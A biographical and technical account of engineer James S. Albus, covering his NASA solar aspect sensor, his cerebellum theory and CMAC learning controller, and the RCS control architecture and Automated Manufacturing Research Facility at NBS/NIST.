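# James S. Albus: career and work, from NASA engineer to NIST robotics leader

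## Education, posts and the satellite sun sensor, 1957–1973

James Sacra Albus (4 May 1935 – 17 April 2011) was an American engineer who worked on satellite instruments, brain theory and robot control. At NASA, around 1960, he invented a sensor that gives a satellite's angle to the sun directly as a binary number. In 1971 he published a theory of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates and learns movement, and he later turned that theory into a robot controller. From 1973 he spent thirty-five years at the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. There he led the robotics work and, with Anthony Barbera and other colleagues, developed a layered control architecture for factories and vehicles. He also wrote books, including one proposing that every citizen receive a dividend from public investment in industry,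 which he called Peoples' Capitalism.

Albus came from Louisville, Kentucky. He earned a degree in physics from Wheaton College in Illinois in 1957 and a master's in electrical engineering from Ohio State University in 1958. He received his doctorate, also in electrical engineering, from the University of Maryland in 1972, after working as an engineer for well over a decade.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
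| 1957–1958 | Physicist-engineer, Project Vanguard, Naval Research Laboratory |
| 1958–1969 | Physicist-engineer, NASA Goddard Space Flight Center |
| 1969–1973 | Head, Cybernetics and Subsystems Development Section, Goddard |
| 1973–1980 | Project manager, sensors and computer control, NBS |
| 1980–1981 | Leader, Programmable Automation Group, NBS |
| 1981–1996 | Chief, Robot Systems Division, NBS/NIST |
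| 1995–1998 | Chief, Intelligent Systems Division, NIST |
| 1998–2008 | Senior NIST Fellow |
| 2008–2009 | Senior Fellow, Krasnow Institute, George Mason University |
| 2008–2011 | Part-time work at Robotic Technology Incorporated and Robotic Research, LLC |

This chronology rests largely on Albus's own CVs. NIST (2025) confirms the start and end dates of his time there, 1973 and 2008, in its list of distinguished alumni. The dates for his two posts as division chief overlap, most likely because the two divisions were one division under successive names. A NIST progress report on work done in 1991 places him in the Robot Systems Division. The name Intelligent Systems Division was in use by July 1994, when Russell (1994) compiled a list of that division's publications going back to 1971. The new name is therefore older than the CV dates suggest, and those dates are probably accurate only to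 within a year or two.

Albus joined Project Vanguard, an early American satellite program, in 1957 at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, where the program began. Short biographies tend to say that he worked at NASA from 1957, but NASA did not open until October 1958. It is not clear from the dates alone how he fitted a year at Ohio State around a 1957 start in Washington. Vanguard I reached orbit on 17 March 1958. Albus moved to NASA's new Goddard center in Maryland that year, before its formal dedication, which NASA (2023) dates to 16 March 1961.

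### Finding which way a satellite points

Many early satellites spun, which kept one axis pointing in a nearly fixed direction without active control, as in a gyroscope. People on the ground still had to work out which direction that was. Readings from a magnetometer or particle counter that faces out of one side of a spacecraft mean little without knowing where that side was facing. Engineers call this direction the satellite's aspect, or attitude, as distinct from its position. Albus and Schaefer (1963) made the same distinction in *Satellite Attitude Determination*. Six numbers describe a spacecraft's position and attitude. The three for position come from calculating its orbit. The other three describe its rotation, and measuring them requires an outside landmark. The sun is a good one because it is bright, small and in a known place.

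In his patent on the device, *Light Sensitive Digital Aspect Sensor*, Albus (1965) described the problems with existing instruments for finding the sun. They followed the sun and produced a continuously varying analogue signal, but the radio link to the ground generally carried binary pulses. Converting the signal required extra circuits on the satellite and more equipment on the ground. Power and weight were so limited that some experimenters did without the sun's direction.

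Albus's sensor measures the sun's angle directly in digital form, so it needs no conversion. A row of photodiodes, small detectors that switch on when light strikes them, sits behind an opaque mask. Partitions separate the diodes so that each receives light only through the slits in its own part of the mask. Together the slits admit light from a thin, flat fan of directions, 90 degrees long and about 4 degrees wide in one version. As the satellite turns, the fan sweeps across the sun once per revolution. The sun's angle along the fan then determines which diodes receive light through their slits and which the mask blocks. A lit diode counts as 1 and a dark diode as 0, so the row forms a binary number. The slit pattern differs from diode to diode so that each sector of the fan has its own number.

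N diodes can produce 2^N patterns of lit and dark, but the sensor can use only 2^N − 1 of them. Albus left out the all-dark pattern because it also occurs when the sun is outside the fan, as it is for most of each revolution. Four diodes therefore give 15 sectors, and six give 63. The resolution also depends on the width of the fan. Four diodes divide a 90-degree fan into steps of 6 degrees, and a narrower version in the patent divides a 30-degree fan into steps of 2 degrees.

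Albus numbered the sectors in Gray code, which Frank Gray had patented in 1953 for pulse-code communication. Neighboring numbers in this code differ in only one digit, so only one diode has to switch when the sun passes from one sector to the next. In a three-diode sensor, for example, the output changes from 010 to 110 between sectors 3 and 4. If the diode switches early or late, the sensor still reads sector 3 or sector 4, and either is acceptable at the boundary. In ordinary binary, the same step goes from 011 to 100, and all three diodes would have to switch at the same instant, which real diodes do not do. If the first came on a little early, the output would briefly be 111, which means sector 7, at the far end of the fan. If it came on late, the output could be 000, which means no sun.

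Equally spaced slits on a block of glass with a refractive index of 1.517 give nearly equal sectors for sun angles up to about 70 degrees. In open air the sectors would be unequal, because the patch of light moves across the sensor with the tangent of the sun's angle, which grows faster than the angle itself. The bending of light in the glass happens to almost cancel this effect. (Albus wrote that the outside angle is nearly equal to the tangent of the inside angle. Strictly, the two are nearly proportional, which is all the design requires.) Two diodes can also share the same slits, one for light from above and one for light from below, which halves the size of the sensor.

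### Why the sun is not enough

If the sensor measures an angle of 60 degrees, the satellite's spin axis could point in any direction 60 degrees from the sun. These directions form a cone around the line to the sun. A better sun sensor would not narrow them down, because the sun is so distant that it is effectively a point, and the reading would stay the same if the whole satellite swung around that line.

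A second landmark that is not on the line to the sun gives a second cone. The two cones generally cross along two lines, and the timing of the two sightings within one revolution shows which line is correct. Albus and Schaefer used the Earth, the Moon or the Earth's magnetic field, depending on the satellite. None is as convenient as the sun. The Moon has phases, and the Earth is a large, cloudy disk that is often only partly lit.

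In a patent application, Albus described sensors for spacecraft that do not spin. Two masks at right angles give the sun's angle to two of the spacecraft's axes. The angle to the third axis follows from these two, because the squares of the cosines of the three angles add up to 1.

### In orbit

Explorer X, launched on 25 March 1961 to measure magnetic fields and plasma, carried a four-diode version of the sensor. The satellite was meant to travel 180,000 miles from the Earth during a planned life of 50 hours, and its aspect system could transmit for five seconds every two minutes. Once per revolution, sunlight through a separate slit set the transmitter to the lowest of its sixteen tones, and after another 20 degrees of rotation the four diodes switched it to one of the other fifteen. A second detector then stepped the tone upward every 2.5 milliseconds for as long as the Earth or the Moon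 stayed in view. The number of steps gave the satellite's height above that body. The design included height above the Moon because the planners had at one stage considered sending the probe there.

The S-3 series of satellites (Explorers XII, XIV and XV) had a larger sensor, with six glass prisms covering 180 degrees in 63 sectors of a little under 3 degrees each. On Explorer XII the telemetry sampled the aspect system only about five times per revolution, far too rarely to catch the sun as it crossed. The circuits therefore stored the angle on six magnetic cores, along with the moment of the crossing, and passed the data to the transmitter three bits at a time. Sensor and circuits together used less than three milliwatts.

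Albus and Schaefer could follow the first minutes of Explorer XII's flight in August 1961 from this record. The satellite was turning at 202.1 revolutions per minute when it released two "yo-yo" weights to slow its spin, which fell to 45.83. The weights did not leave at quite the same moment, and the satellite began to wobble, its axis tracing a cone about 5.5 degrees from the center line. Nearly nine minutes later it separated from the spent rocket stage and unfolded its four solar paddles. This slowed the spin to 27.8 revolutions per minute and reduced the wobble to about one degree. The wobble died away within about 48 hours. All of this went more or less according to plan, but several weeks later the satellite started to spin faster.

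Nothing on board could account for the gain. It was also the same at every height along the orbit, which ruled out the Earth's air and magnetic field as causes. Albus and Schaefer attributed it to the very slight pressure of sunlight on the paddles, which were angled like the blades of a propeller.

Fedor (1963), in *The Effect of Solar Radiation Pressure on the Spin of Explorer XII*, calculated whether sunlight could account for the satellite's gain in spin, which was about 20 percent over four months. Fedor, who also worked at Goddard, modeled the force of direct and reflected sunlight on each paddle, computed the combined effect on an IBM 7090, and matched the recorded spin to within about one percent. The greatest torque in the calculation was 2 × 10⁻⁷ foot-pounds. Over 120 days, a torque of that size would add about 5.6 revolutions per minute to a satellite with Explorer XII's moment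 of inertia, or a fifth of the initial 27.8. The least certain number in the analysis is the reflectivity of the paddles, which Fedor had to estimate from tests on plain solar cells. The sun angles came from Albus's aspect sensor on the satellite, which had also revealed the increase in spin.

The theory also predicts that the propeller should work in reverse when the sun shines from the other side, and Explorer XIV did this in late 1962. Its spin rose while the angle between its axis and the sun was above 90 degrees, held steady at 90, and fell afterwards. The wobble left over from launch shrank at first, as it should, but then unexpectedly grew sharply. It levelled off around 5 November and began to subside a month later. Albus and Schaefer suspected an onboard electromagnet that switched on and off in pulses, though they called this explanation tentative and had not finished the analysis.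 If the pulses fell into step with the rotation, each could push against the Earth's magnetic field at the same point in the turn and build up the wobble. This endangered the experiments that depended on direction, but a computer program at Goddard could reconstruct the satellite's whole history of spin and wobble from the digital output.

Readings taken over several weeks could give the sun's angle more precisely than the sensor's 3-degree sectors. The sun's apparent position shifts by about a degree a day, so the reading on a steady satellite eventually crosses from one sector into the next, and the engineers knew the sector edges accurately from calibration. For the communications satellite Relay, Albus and Schaefer drew a smooth curve through many days of readings and got a much more precise angle than any single reading could give. Later designers refined the sensor itself. *Precision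 digital solar aspect sensor* describes a model that interpolates between its steps and resolves about 14 arc-seconds, some 700 times finer than the S-3 sensor.

Two other satellites took the method further. On Explorer XVII, curved prisms gathered about ten times as much light, enough for the sensor to work from a half moon at night. The Interplanetary Monitoring Platform, still in preparation in 1963, had a very slow radio link that could carry only 45 bits of aspect data every 80 seconds. Albus and Schaefer describe a circuit that lets the satellite send one number instead of two. Finding the direction of the Earth's center requires the midpoint between the moment the satellite's detector beam meets the Earth's edge (t₁) and the moment it leaves (t₂). A counter runs at 200 counts per second until t₁ and at half that rate until t₂. The total is 200t₁ + 100(t₂ − t₁), or 100(t₁ + t₂), which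 is what a counter at full speed would have reached at the midpoint, so the satellite needs no arithmetic unit to average the two times.

By 1967 NASA's general literature covered the device. Hatcher (1967), in *A Survey of Attitude Sensors for Spacecraft*, treated solar aspect sensors as a separate class, useful mainly for recording a spinning vehicle's attitude. Other kinds of sun sensor were used for steering, such as those that kept the solar panels of the Ranger and Mariner probes facing the sun.

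### Patent, award and promotion

Albus applied for a patent on the sensor on 10 March 1961, fifteen days before Explorer X flew. That September, *Digital solar aspect sensor* (Albus, 1961) described the device to NASA's engineers in a nine-page technical note, which the public could buy for fifty cents. The Patent Office granted the patent on 7 September 1965. The rights went to the US government, which could use the invention without paying royalties.

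In 1962 NASA gave Albus a cash award for the sun sensor. A contributor's note in an engineering journal the following year called it the highest NASA had granted up to then, though contributors usually supply such notes themselves. If this was a record, it did not last. NASA (2013) names a $35,000 award to Francis Rogallo of its Langley center, for a flexible wing, as the largest of the decade. The same journal note credits Albus with the optical aspect sensors on seven Goddard satellites and more than ten sounding rockets, and his later biographies give the total as over fifteen NASA spacecraft.

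In 1963 he became acting head of Goddard's Video Techniques Section. From 1969 until he left for NBS in March 1973, he headed the Cybernetics and Subsystems Development Section. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and by then Albus was working on both. He published a theory of the cerebellum in 1971 and received a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1972.

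## A theory of the cerebellum and the CMAC controller, 1965–1979

Albus began studying the brain in the 1960s, while he was still building instruments for satellites. He recalled in *A Computational Theory of Mind*, an autobiographical essay, that he thought it might be possible to work out within his lifetime how the brain produces intelligence, and he took graduate courses in control theory, biophysics and neuropsychology. He then found a problem he could work on in *The Cerebellum as a Neuronal Machine*, by John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai, which described in detail which cells of the cerebellum connect to which. The book appeared in 1967, although Albus remembered the year as 1965.

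The wiring reminded Albus of the perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the 1950s. A perceptron sorts input patterns into two classes. Every input line has a positive or negative weight, and the machine fires if the weights of the active lines add up to more than a threshold. Training lowers the weights of the active lines when the machine fires but should not, and raises them when it should fire but does not.

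In 1969, the British neuroscientist David Marr published a theory of the cerebellum based on the same book. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (1971), Albus wrote that he had developed his theory independently, though he also described it as an extension of Marr's. He thanked Anthony Barbera, later his colleague at NBS, for criticism. In August 1971, NASA published a related technical note by Albus, *A Model for Memory in the Brain*.

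### The circuit

Signals enter the cerebellum on two kinds of fiber. Mossy fibers bring information from the muscles, joints, skin and cerebral cortex. They end on granule cells, the most numerous cells in the brain (Albus used an estimate of 30 billion in the human cerebellum). A typical granule cell receives input from about four mossy fibers. It sends a thin fiber toward the surface, where it splits like a T and runs about 1.5 millimeters in each direction. Anatomists call these parallel fibers because they run side by side.

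The branches of each Purkinje cell spread out in a flat fan a quarter of a millimeter across. About 200,000 parallel fibers pass through each fan, and nearly every one makes a contact, or synapse, with it. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. Their firing inhibits the cells beneath them in the cerebellar nuclei, which fire more when the Purkinje cells pause.

Each Purkinje cell also has a single climbing fiber, which winds up its trunk and makes many strong contacts. In an awake animal, the fiber fires about two short bursts per second. After each burst, the Purkinje cell fires once and then goes quiet for 15 to 30 milliseconds.

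In Albus's theory the Purkinje cell is the part of the perceptron that responds, the parallel-fiber synapses are its adjustable weights, and the climbing fiber carries the teaching signal. The granule cells make the patterns easier to tell apart. Albus illustrated this with a perceptron with two input lines that must fire for 01 and 10, but not for 00 or 11. No weights can do this, because each line's weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, and since the threshold cannot be negative (or the perceptron would fire for 00), the two weights together would exceed it as well. But if a recoder first turns the four patterns into 00100, 01001, 10000 and 00010, the task becomes easy, because no two of them share an active line.

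The cerebellum has at least a hundred granule cells for every mossy fiber, so it has plenty of capacity for such recoding. Albus proposed that Golgi cells, another cell type, act like an automatic volume control, keeping only about 1 percent of the parallel fibers active at once. He also simulated a small version with 20 mossy fibers and 2,000 granule cells. Two very similar input patterns produced granule-cell patterns that partly overlapped but were easy to distinguish.

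### Weakening or strengthening

Marr and Albus agreed that the climbing fiber trains the parallel-fiber synapses, but Marr thought active synapses grow stronger when the climbing fiber fires, while Albus thought they grow weaker.

In his version, a climbing-fiber burst makes the Purkinje cell pause. If the parallel fibers make the cell fire again before it has fully recovered, that firing counts as an error, and every active synapse weakens in proportion to how strongly it was exciting the cell. After enough repetitions, the parallel-fiber pattern excites the cell less, and the cell pauses whenever the pattern appears, even without the climbing-fiber burst. This is a conditioned reflex like those Pavlov trained in dogs, and the mossy-fiber pattern corresponds to the bell.

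Albus used this to explain how practice makes a movement automatic. In his account, higher centers in the brain send a first command while the limb is at rest, and the cerebellum links that command to the mossy-fiber pattern for the resting limb. As the limb moves, it produces a new pattern, and the cerebellum links the second command to that one. Eventually each position of the limb triggers the next command, and the higher centers do little more than start and stop the sequence.

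Weakening synapses went against nearly every theory of learning at the time, and Albus gave three reasons for it. First, climbing fibers were known to make Purkinje cells pause, so learning to pause should mean less excitation. Second, the best training methods for perceptrons correct errors, and a synapse can more easily detect a wrong firing than a wrong silence. Third, a stronger synapse makes the cell fire more, which strengthens the synapse further, until it reaches its maximum. If one Purkinje cell receives climbing-fiber bursts twice as often as its neighbor, its synapse at first grows about twice as strong, but with enough practice both reach the maximum and the learned difference disappears, whereas people usually get better at a skill as they practice it.

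Albus argued that weakening would not eventually bring every synapse to zero, because a weak synapse contributes little to any error and so loses little more strength. He also supposed that new synapses keep growing, but that a weakened synapse never recovers.

Marr estimated that a Purkinje cell could learn about 200 patterns, while Albus's estimate was on the order of 200,000. Albus got the larger number by assuming that synapses on basket and stellate cells could weaken too. These cells inhibit Purkinje cells, so weakening their input reduces the inhibition and allows learning to raise or lower a Purkinje cell's activity. His figure is probably too high, because each basket cell inhibits about 50 Purkinje cells and its synapses cannot be adjusted to suit just one of them.

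### Ito's experiments and later reviews

In 1982 Ito and his colleagues found the weakening experimentally. When parallel fibers and the climbing fiber were active together, the synapses between the parallel fibers and the Purkinje cell weakened for a long time, an effect known as long-term depression. Albus compared his theory with Marr's in a paper for *Cerebellar Models of Associative Memory* (Raugh, 1989), and wrote that he alone had predicted this effect. Of the two, only Albus had, but *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues, 2020) lists depression as part of Ito's model too. Ito's rule is simpler because it requires activity only in the parallel fiber and the climbing fiber, whereas Albus's also requires the Purkinje cell to fire.

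Later experiments contradicted Albus on recovery. Parallel-fiber synapses grow stronger when they are active and the climbing fiber is silent, so the same synapse can weaken or strengthen. Weakening therefore no longer risks using up the synapses, and Albus's supply of fresh ones is not needed to prevent that. Kawato and colleagues report that, after some controversy, researchers now agree that this two-way change is necessary for several kinds of motor learning.

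His idea about the inhibitory cells has held up better. In 1989 Albus conceded that nobody had yet seen learning in basket cells. In *The cerebellar microcircuit as an adaptive filter*, Dean, Porrill and colleagues later counted plasticity in the inhibitory cells among the findings that fit their view of the circuit. They concluded that many models in the Marr–Albus family are in effect adaptive filters, devices that adjust their weights until their output cancels an error.

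Kawato and colleagues make two broader criticisms. One is that Marr and Albus treated the cerebellum as if it controlled movement by itself. In Ito's model it is a side path that adjusts what other parts of the brain already do, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The criticism fits Albus's account of learned sequences, but it fits another part of his 1971 paper less well. There, mossy fibers also excite the cerebellar nuclei directly and Purkinje cells adjust the strength of the resulting reflex, which is quite close to Ito's side path.

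Kawato and colleagues also criticize Marr and Albus for treating the task as pattern recognition, when most movement requires a continuously varying output. This is only partly fair to Albus, who wrote that his Purkinje cells store relative firing rates and need not simply be on or off. Kawato and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment that favors recognition. Highly trained rabbits either blinked at a learned signal with a standard strength or did not blink at all, even when the experimenters added noise to the mossy-fiber input. But recordings from the cerebellum often follow the speed and force of a movement, and continuous control seems the better description overall. Albus next developed a machine with a continuous output.

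### The learning arm and CMAC

Albus completed his doctoral thesis, *Theoretical and Experimental Aspects of a Cerebellar Model*, in December 1972. NIST's catalogue lists it under 1973, when it appeared in *Dissertation Abstracts*. By his own account, he showed in the thesis that his model of the cerebellum could learn to control a robot arm in coordinated movements. One command in the experiments was "slap", as in swatting a mosquito.

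After Albus moved to NBS, his *A New Approach to Manipulator Control* (1975) described the controller in full and named it the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC). Robot engineers usually found the speed for each joint by solving trigonometric equations. These work well enough for joint angles and speeds, but become unmanageable when they must also cover bending, touch and changing forces. Albus doubted that a squirrel solves such equations when it jumps between trees. CMAC instead looks up its output in a memory. Its input combines a higher-level command with sensor readings, and its output is the drive signal for one joint.

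An ordinary table would need a separate entry for every combination of inputs, and learning one entry would not help with the others. In CMAC, each input activates several memory cells, and similar inputs activate many of the same ones. The output is the sum of the numbers, called weights, stored in the active cells. During training, a teacher supplies the correct output, and the controller changes each active weight by the same amount, which is the learning rate times the error, divided by the number of active cells (Xing, 2017, *A Historical Review of Forty Years of Research on CMAC*).

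Suppose four cells are active at a time, all weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1. Input 1 activates cells a, b, c and d. Its neighbor, input 2, activates b, c, d and e. The correct output is 8 for input 1 and 10 for input 2.

| Step | Weight of a | Weight of b, c and d (each) | Weight of e | Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
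| Train input 1 to 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Train input 2 to 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Train input 1 to 8 again | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 8 | 7.75 |

After the first lesson, input 2 gives 6 without having been trained. Albus called this generalization. The next lesson raises the values in the shared cells and makes the answer for input 1 wrong. He called this learning interference. Repeating the two lessons removes the error in this case. Each correction changes the other answer by three-quarters of the error it removes, so the errors shrink from 4 to 3 to 2.25 and toward zero. The shared cells settle at about 2.57 each, and cells a and e settle at about 0.29 and 2.29, which accounts for the difference between the two answers, 8 and 10.

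With two inputs, each memory cell covers a small block of input values, and the blocks form four overlapping grids, each shifted a little from the others. Any pair of input values falls into one block on each grid. The designer can make the blocks long in the direction of any input that matters little for a particular joint. An elbow, for instance, depends more on its own position than on the wrist's.

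Albus (1975), in *Data Storage in the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC)*, wrote that training converges if the control function is smooth enough. Wong and Sideris (1992), in *Learning convergence in the cerebellar model articulation controller*, offered a proof that it converges with arbitrary accuracy on any training data. This seems too strong for more than one input. Albus was right to be more cautious, because his own two-input example has 35 combinations of input values but only 20 memory cells, and 20 weights cannot reproduce 35 arbitrary numbers.

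### Speed and memory

Albus often said that CMAC learns much faster than backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks with several layers, but his estimates of the advantage varied. In *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, a NIST retrospective he wrote with the same title as his 1975 paper, he put it at a factor of at least ten, citing work by the engineer Thomas Miller. In his autobiographical essay, he put it at "orders of magnitude".

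Some advantage is plausible because CMAC has only one layer of weights to train, and each training example changes only a few of them. Backpropagation has to trace the error back through every layer and usually changes most of the network's weights. Xing also credits the restricted connections with faster learning and a smaller risk of getting stuck on a poor solution.

CMAC can require an enormous memory. Albus considered a robot with ten inputs, each with 30 distinguishable values, which gives 30¹⁰ (about 590 trillion) combinations and a similar order of possible cells. He therefore used hashing, which assigns the cells of a huge imaginary memory to places in a small real one in a fixed but random-looking way. (Hashing is already in the 1975 paper, although Xing dates its use in CMAC to the 1990s.) Unrelated inputs then sometimes share a place by accident. With 20 active cells and 2,000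 real places, Albus calculated that two unrelated inputs have an 82 percent chance of sharing none and a 16.5 percent chance of sharing just one. With 20,000 places, the chance of sharing none rises to 98 percent. He relied on further training to correct for the remaining collisions, although Xing cites later work in which hashing slowed learning and made the results less accurate.

Hashing also does not reduce the amount of training CMAC needs. CMAC generalizes only to nearby inputs, and a robot with ten input variables could practice in only a tiny fraction of the possible regions. Xing notes that CMAC can interpolate poorly when examples are sparse, that it needs many more weights than an ordinary layered network, and that its output changes in steps and so has no derivative. Later versions replaced the steps with smooth curves. Albus's claim about speed is therefore reasonable for a smooth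 function of a few inputs, which a joint controller often needs, but it does not show that CMAC learns faster in general.

### An award, a quiet decade and tile coding

Albus reported that in 1976 CMAC received an IR-100 award, which *Industrial Research* magazine gave to what it considered the year's hundred most important industrial innovations. He also described an automated forklift that used CMAC and infrared sensors to find and pick up pallets. In the NIST retrospective, he acknowledged that CMAC's immediate effect on research was modest, which he blamed on the low standing of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 critique of perceptrons. At NBS, however, CMAC led directly to the layered control system RCS.

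Albus also presented the model to hobbyists in a series of articles for the computer magazine BYTE. The third part, in the August 1979 issue, was about whether CMAC accurately represents the brain. Xing doubts that it does, citing evidence from eyelid conditioning that the cerebellum can learn to respond to either of two signals alone but not to both together. This is a strange example to use against Albus, since he used the same 01-and-10 problem in 1971 to explain what granule cells are for.

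Interest in CMAC returned in the 1980s. A group in Darmstadt developed a related memory for learning controllers, and Parks and Militzer (1989) analyzed it alongside CMAC in *Convergence Properties of Associative Memory Storage for Learning Control Systems*. Miller used CMAC to control robot arms. In *On correction prediction in man and robot*, van Duijneveldt (2019) trained a CMAC on a simulated robot leg and found that it could predict a corrective signal 30 milliseconds ahead.

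CMAC's overlapping grids have been used most widely in reinforcement learning, where the method is called tile coding. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards rather than from correct outputs supplied by a teacher. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto teach tile coding in their standard textbook, where one example is a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The car's position and velocity select one tile on each grid, and the weights of those tiles add up to an estimate of future reward for each action. The program then corrects the weights using the rewards and its own later estimates. The method works well with two inputs, but the number of tiles still multiplies with each added input, as it did for Albus's robot arm.

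## Robotics at NBS and NIST: factories, cranes and unmanned vehicles, 1973–2008

John Evans, an astrophysicist, ran a small automation group at NBS. NASA had shown little interest in Albus's ideas about robot control, but Evans hired him almost on the spot, according to *Automating the Future* (Zenzen, 2001), a history that NIST commissioned. Anthony Barbera, who had met Albus at NASA in the late 1960s, joined NBS in late 1974, soon after earning a doctorate in biophysics. Albus and Barbera worked with Mary Lynn Fitzgerald and others to develop the Real-time Control System (RCS) on a small test arm designed at Stanford.

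Almost any kind of program can run a robot with one or two simple sensors. When a robot has many sensors, a single program has to allow for a huge number of combinations of readings, which makes it very hard to write and almost impossible to correct. Albus's solution was hierarchical control, in which each layer turns a command from above into simpler commands for the layer below, as orders pass down through an army.

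The first version of RCS used tables of rules. Each row described a situation (the current command, the step the robot had reached and the sensor readings) and gave the next step and the command to send to the level below. Albus took this idea from CMAC, which can work through a sequence of steps if some of its outputs feed back into its inputs. About every 20 milliseconds, each module read its inputs from a shared memory, found the matching row and wrote its outputs back. Because the modules communicated only through this memory, they could be written in different programming languages and run on different computers. An operator could stop the system at any point and inspect its state.

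### Inside a layer

In later versions of RCS, each layer has four parts. Sensory processing compares sensor readings with the layer's predictions and updates the world model, the layer's internal estimate of its surroundings. Behavior generation proposes several plans for carrying out the current command, and the world model predicts the result of each. Value judgment scores these results for cost, risk and benefit. Behavior generation then chooses the best plan and sends its first steps to the layer below. The cycle repeats as new readings arrive, so a layer can change its plan while the layer below is still carrying it out. Value judgment became a separate module only in the 1990s, and the factory controllers of the 1980s mostly followed rules programmers had written in advance.

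Higher layers plan further ahead and over larger areas, but in less detail. In 4D/RCS, the version for unmanned vehicles, the lowest layer plans 0.05 seconds ahead and the next three plan 0.5, 5 and about 50 seconds ahead. Above the single vehicle, a layer for a small group plans ten minutes ahead and a layer for a platoon plans two hours ahead. This keeps the planning in each layer manageable, because longer plans have coarser steps.

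### From an order to a motor command

The largest early test of RCS was the Automated Manufacturing Research Facility (AMRF), an experimental factory at NBS. Its designers planned five levels of control: facility, shop, cell, workstation and equipment. They never built the shop level, as Albus wrote in NIST's *The Automated Manufacturing Research Facility*, so orders entered at the cell. An order for a small aluminum box would go through roughly these steps, with the robot's own controller divided into further layers:

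| Layer | Command from above | Commands to the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Make one box | Deliver a metal blank, machine it, collect the box |
| Workstation | Machine the blank | Load the blank, clamp it, cut it, unload it |
| Robot, task | Load the blank | Find the blank, grasp it, carry it to the clamp |
| Robot, path | Carry it to the clamp | A series of positions for the hand |
| Robot, joints | Move the hand to the next position | A drive signal for each joint |

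The lowest layer measures each joint's angle, compares it with the target angle and adjusts the drive signal to reduce the difference. On the large hydraulic robot at one workstation, this signal opened or closed a valve.

Sensors also affected the higher layers. To find a blank on its tray, the robot flashed a thin plane of light across it and photographed the line of light from a slightly different angle. The line appeared as a V on the corner of a box and as a curve on a cylinder, and its position in the picture gave the distance by triangulation. The robot could therefore detect a missing or crooked blank before trying to pick it up. Albus had the idea of using structured light in this way, and Ernest Kent, who had a doctorate in neurophysiology and psychology, turned it into a working vision system. Afternoon sun through the shop windows interfered with the system until NBS painted the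 windows black.

Albus and Roger Nagel, a computer scientist in his group, kept the instructions for making each part in one database and the current state of the factory in another. They worked out this design at Nagel's kitchen table one Sunday morning. With it, the factory could switch to a different product by loading new part data, without new controllers. Steel mills and oil refineries already had hierarchical control, but Zenzen writes that they used at most two or three layers and few sensors.

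### The Automated Manufacturing Research Facility

The AMRF was meant for companies that make metal parts in small batches. A study from the early 1970s had found that a part in such a shop spent only about 1.5 percent of its time being cut, and that the average machine tool was cutting only about 15 percent of the time. Large car makers could afford an automatic line for a single product, but a small shop needed equipment that could switch quickly between products. In *Automated Manufacturing Research Facility of the National Bureau of Standards*, Simpson, Hocken and Albus (1981) proposed using the AMRF for research on measurement and on interface standards, which let machines from different makers work together. The team therefore bought robots, computers and machine tools from as many companies as it reasonably could.

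Zenzen credits Albus with the factory's control system but traces the plan for a full-scale factory to two of his colleagues, Russell Young and Robert Hocken. Young insisted on real machines because he thought industry would ignore a table-top model. Albus, Hocken and John Simpson, the physicist who directed their center, then looked for funding around Washington.

Congress authorized $2 million for the 1981 fiscal year and $4 million for 1982. From 1983 the Navy contributed $2 million to $6 million a year because it wanted to make spare parts for its ships on demand. In his autobiographical essay, Albus gave the total cost as $80 million. Zenzen gives no total, but she writes that about 40 percent of the money came from outside NBS, most of it from the Navy. Forty percent of $80 million is $32 million, or a little under $3 million a year from 1983 until the Navy withdrew in 1994. Albus's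 figure is plausible because this is consistent with the Navy's annual contributions.

*A Control System for an Automated Manufacturing Research Facility* (Albus, Barbera and colleagues, 1984) described the first three workstations, which handled milling, turning (cutting round parts on a lathe) and materials delivery. Malcolm Baldrige, the Secretary of Commerce, started the first public demonstration on 14 November 1983. The whole system had first worked together at around midnight the night before. Baldrige held the key down instead of pressing it once and ordered about 32 parts. This would have crashed the system, but Charles McLean, who had written the cell controller, had happened to increase its limit by 25 orders the previous night.

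The demonstration made the factory look more finished than it was. Edward Barkmeyer, who ran the network, later said the team had faked about half of the original software design. A full run succeeded in March 1984, when the factory made one each of eight parts before the delivery cart's battery went flat.

By December 1986 six workstations were running together. One could turn a simple design entered by a visitor into a finished brass part in about 20 minutes. The turning workstation ran for 25 hours without an operator and made more than 150 metal containers. The researchers also made its lathe about ten times more accurate by measuring its regular errors and correcting for them in software, a method from Hocken's measurement group. But the shared database took between 30 seconds and several minutes to answer a request. For demonstrations, the staff at one workstation fetched the data beforehand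 and started the machines when the visitors came close.

Albus ran the robotics side as a division chief. Hocken recalled that the two were good salesmen together but "could argue like cats and dogs" over technical questions. Albus does not seem to have been a rigid manager. Before one demonstration, the program manager banned further software changes. An engineer, Harry Scott, was making one anyway, and Albus ran across the shop floor toward him. Scott finished before Albus reached him, then explained the change, and Albus let it stand.

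### Out of the laboratory

The results outside NBS were mixed. For the Mare Island Naval Shipyard in California, the team built an automated workstation that cut the time to make a submarine pipe connector from 17 hours to about 20 minutes. Albus reports this saving in his NIST account but omits what followed. According to Zenzen, shipyard workers resisted the machine, and within three months of its delivery the government announced a 30 percent cut in the workforce. The Navy then retired the submarines that needed the connectors, and the workstation ended up at a community college.

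The team's next project was a workstation for the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in New Hampshire. This time, the yard's programmers took turns coming to NIST to help write the software. The workstation cut the time for a bolt or similar fastener from 90 minutes to 15, and it was still in use in 2000.

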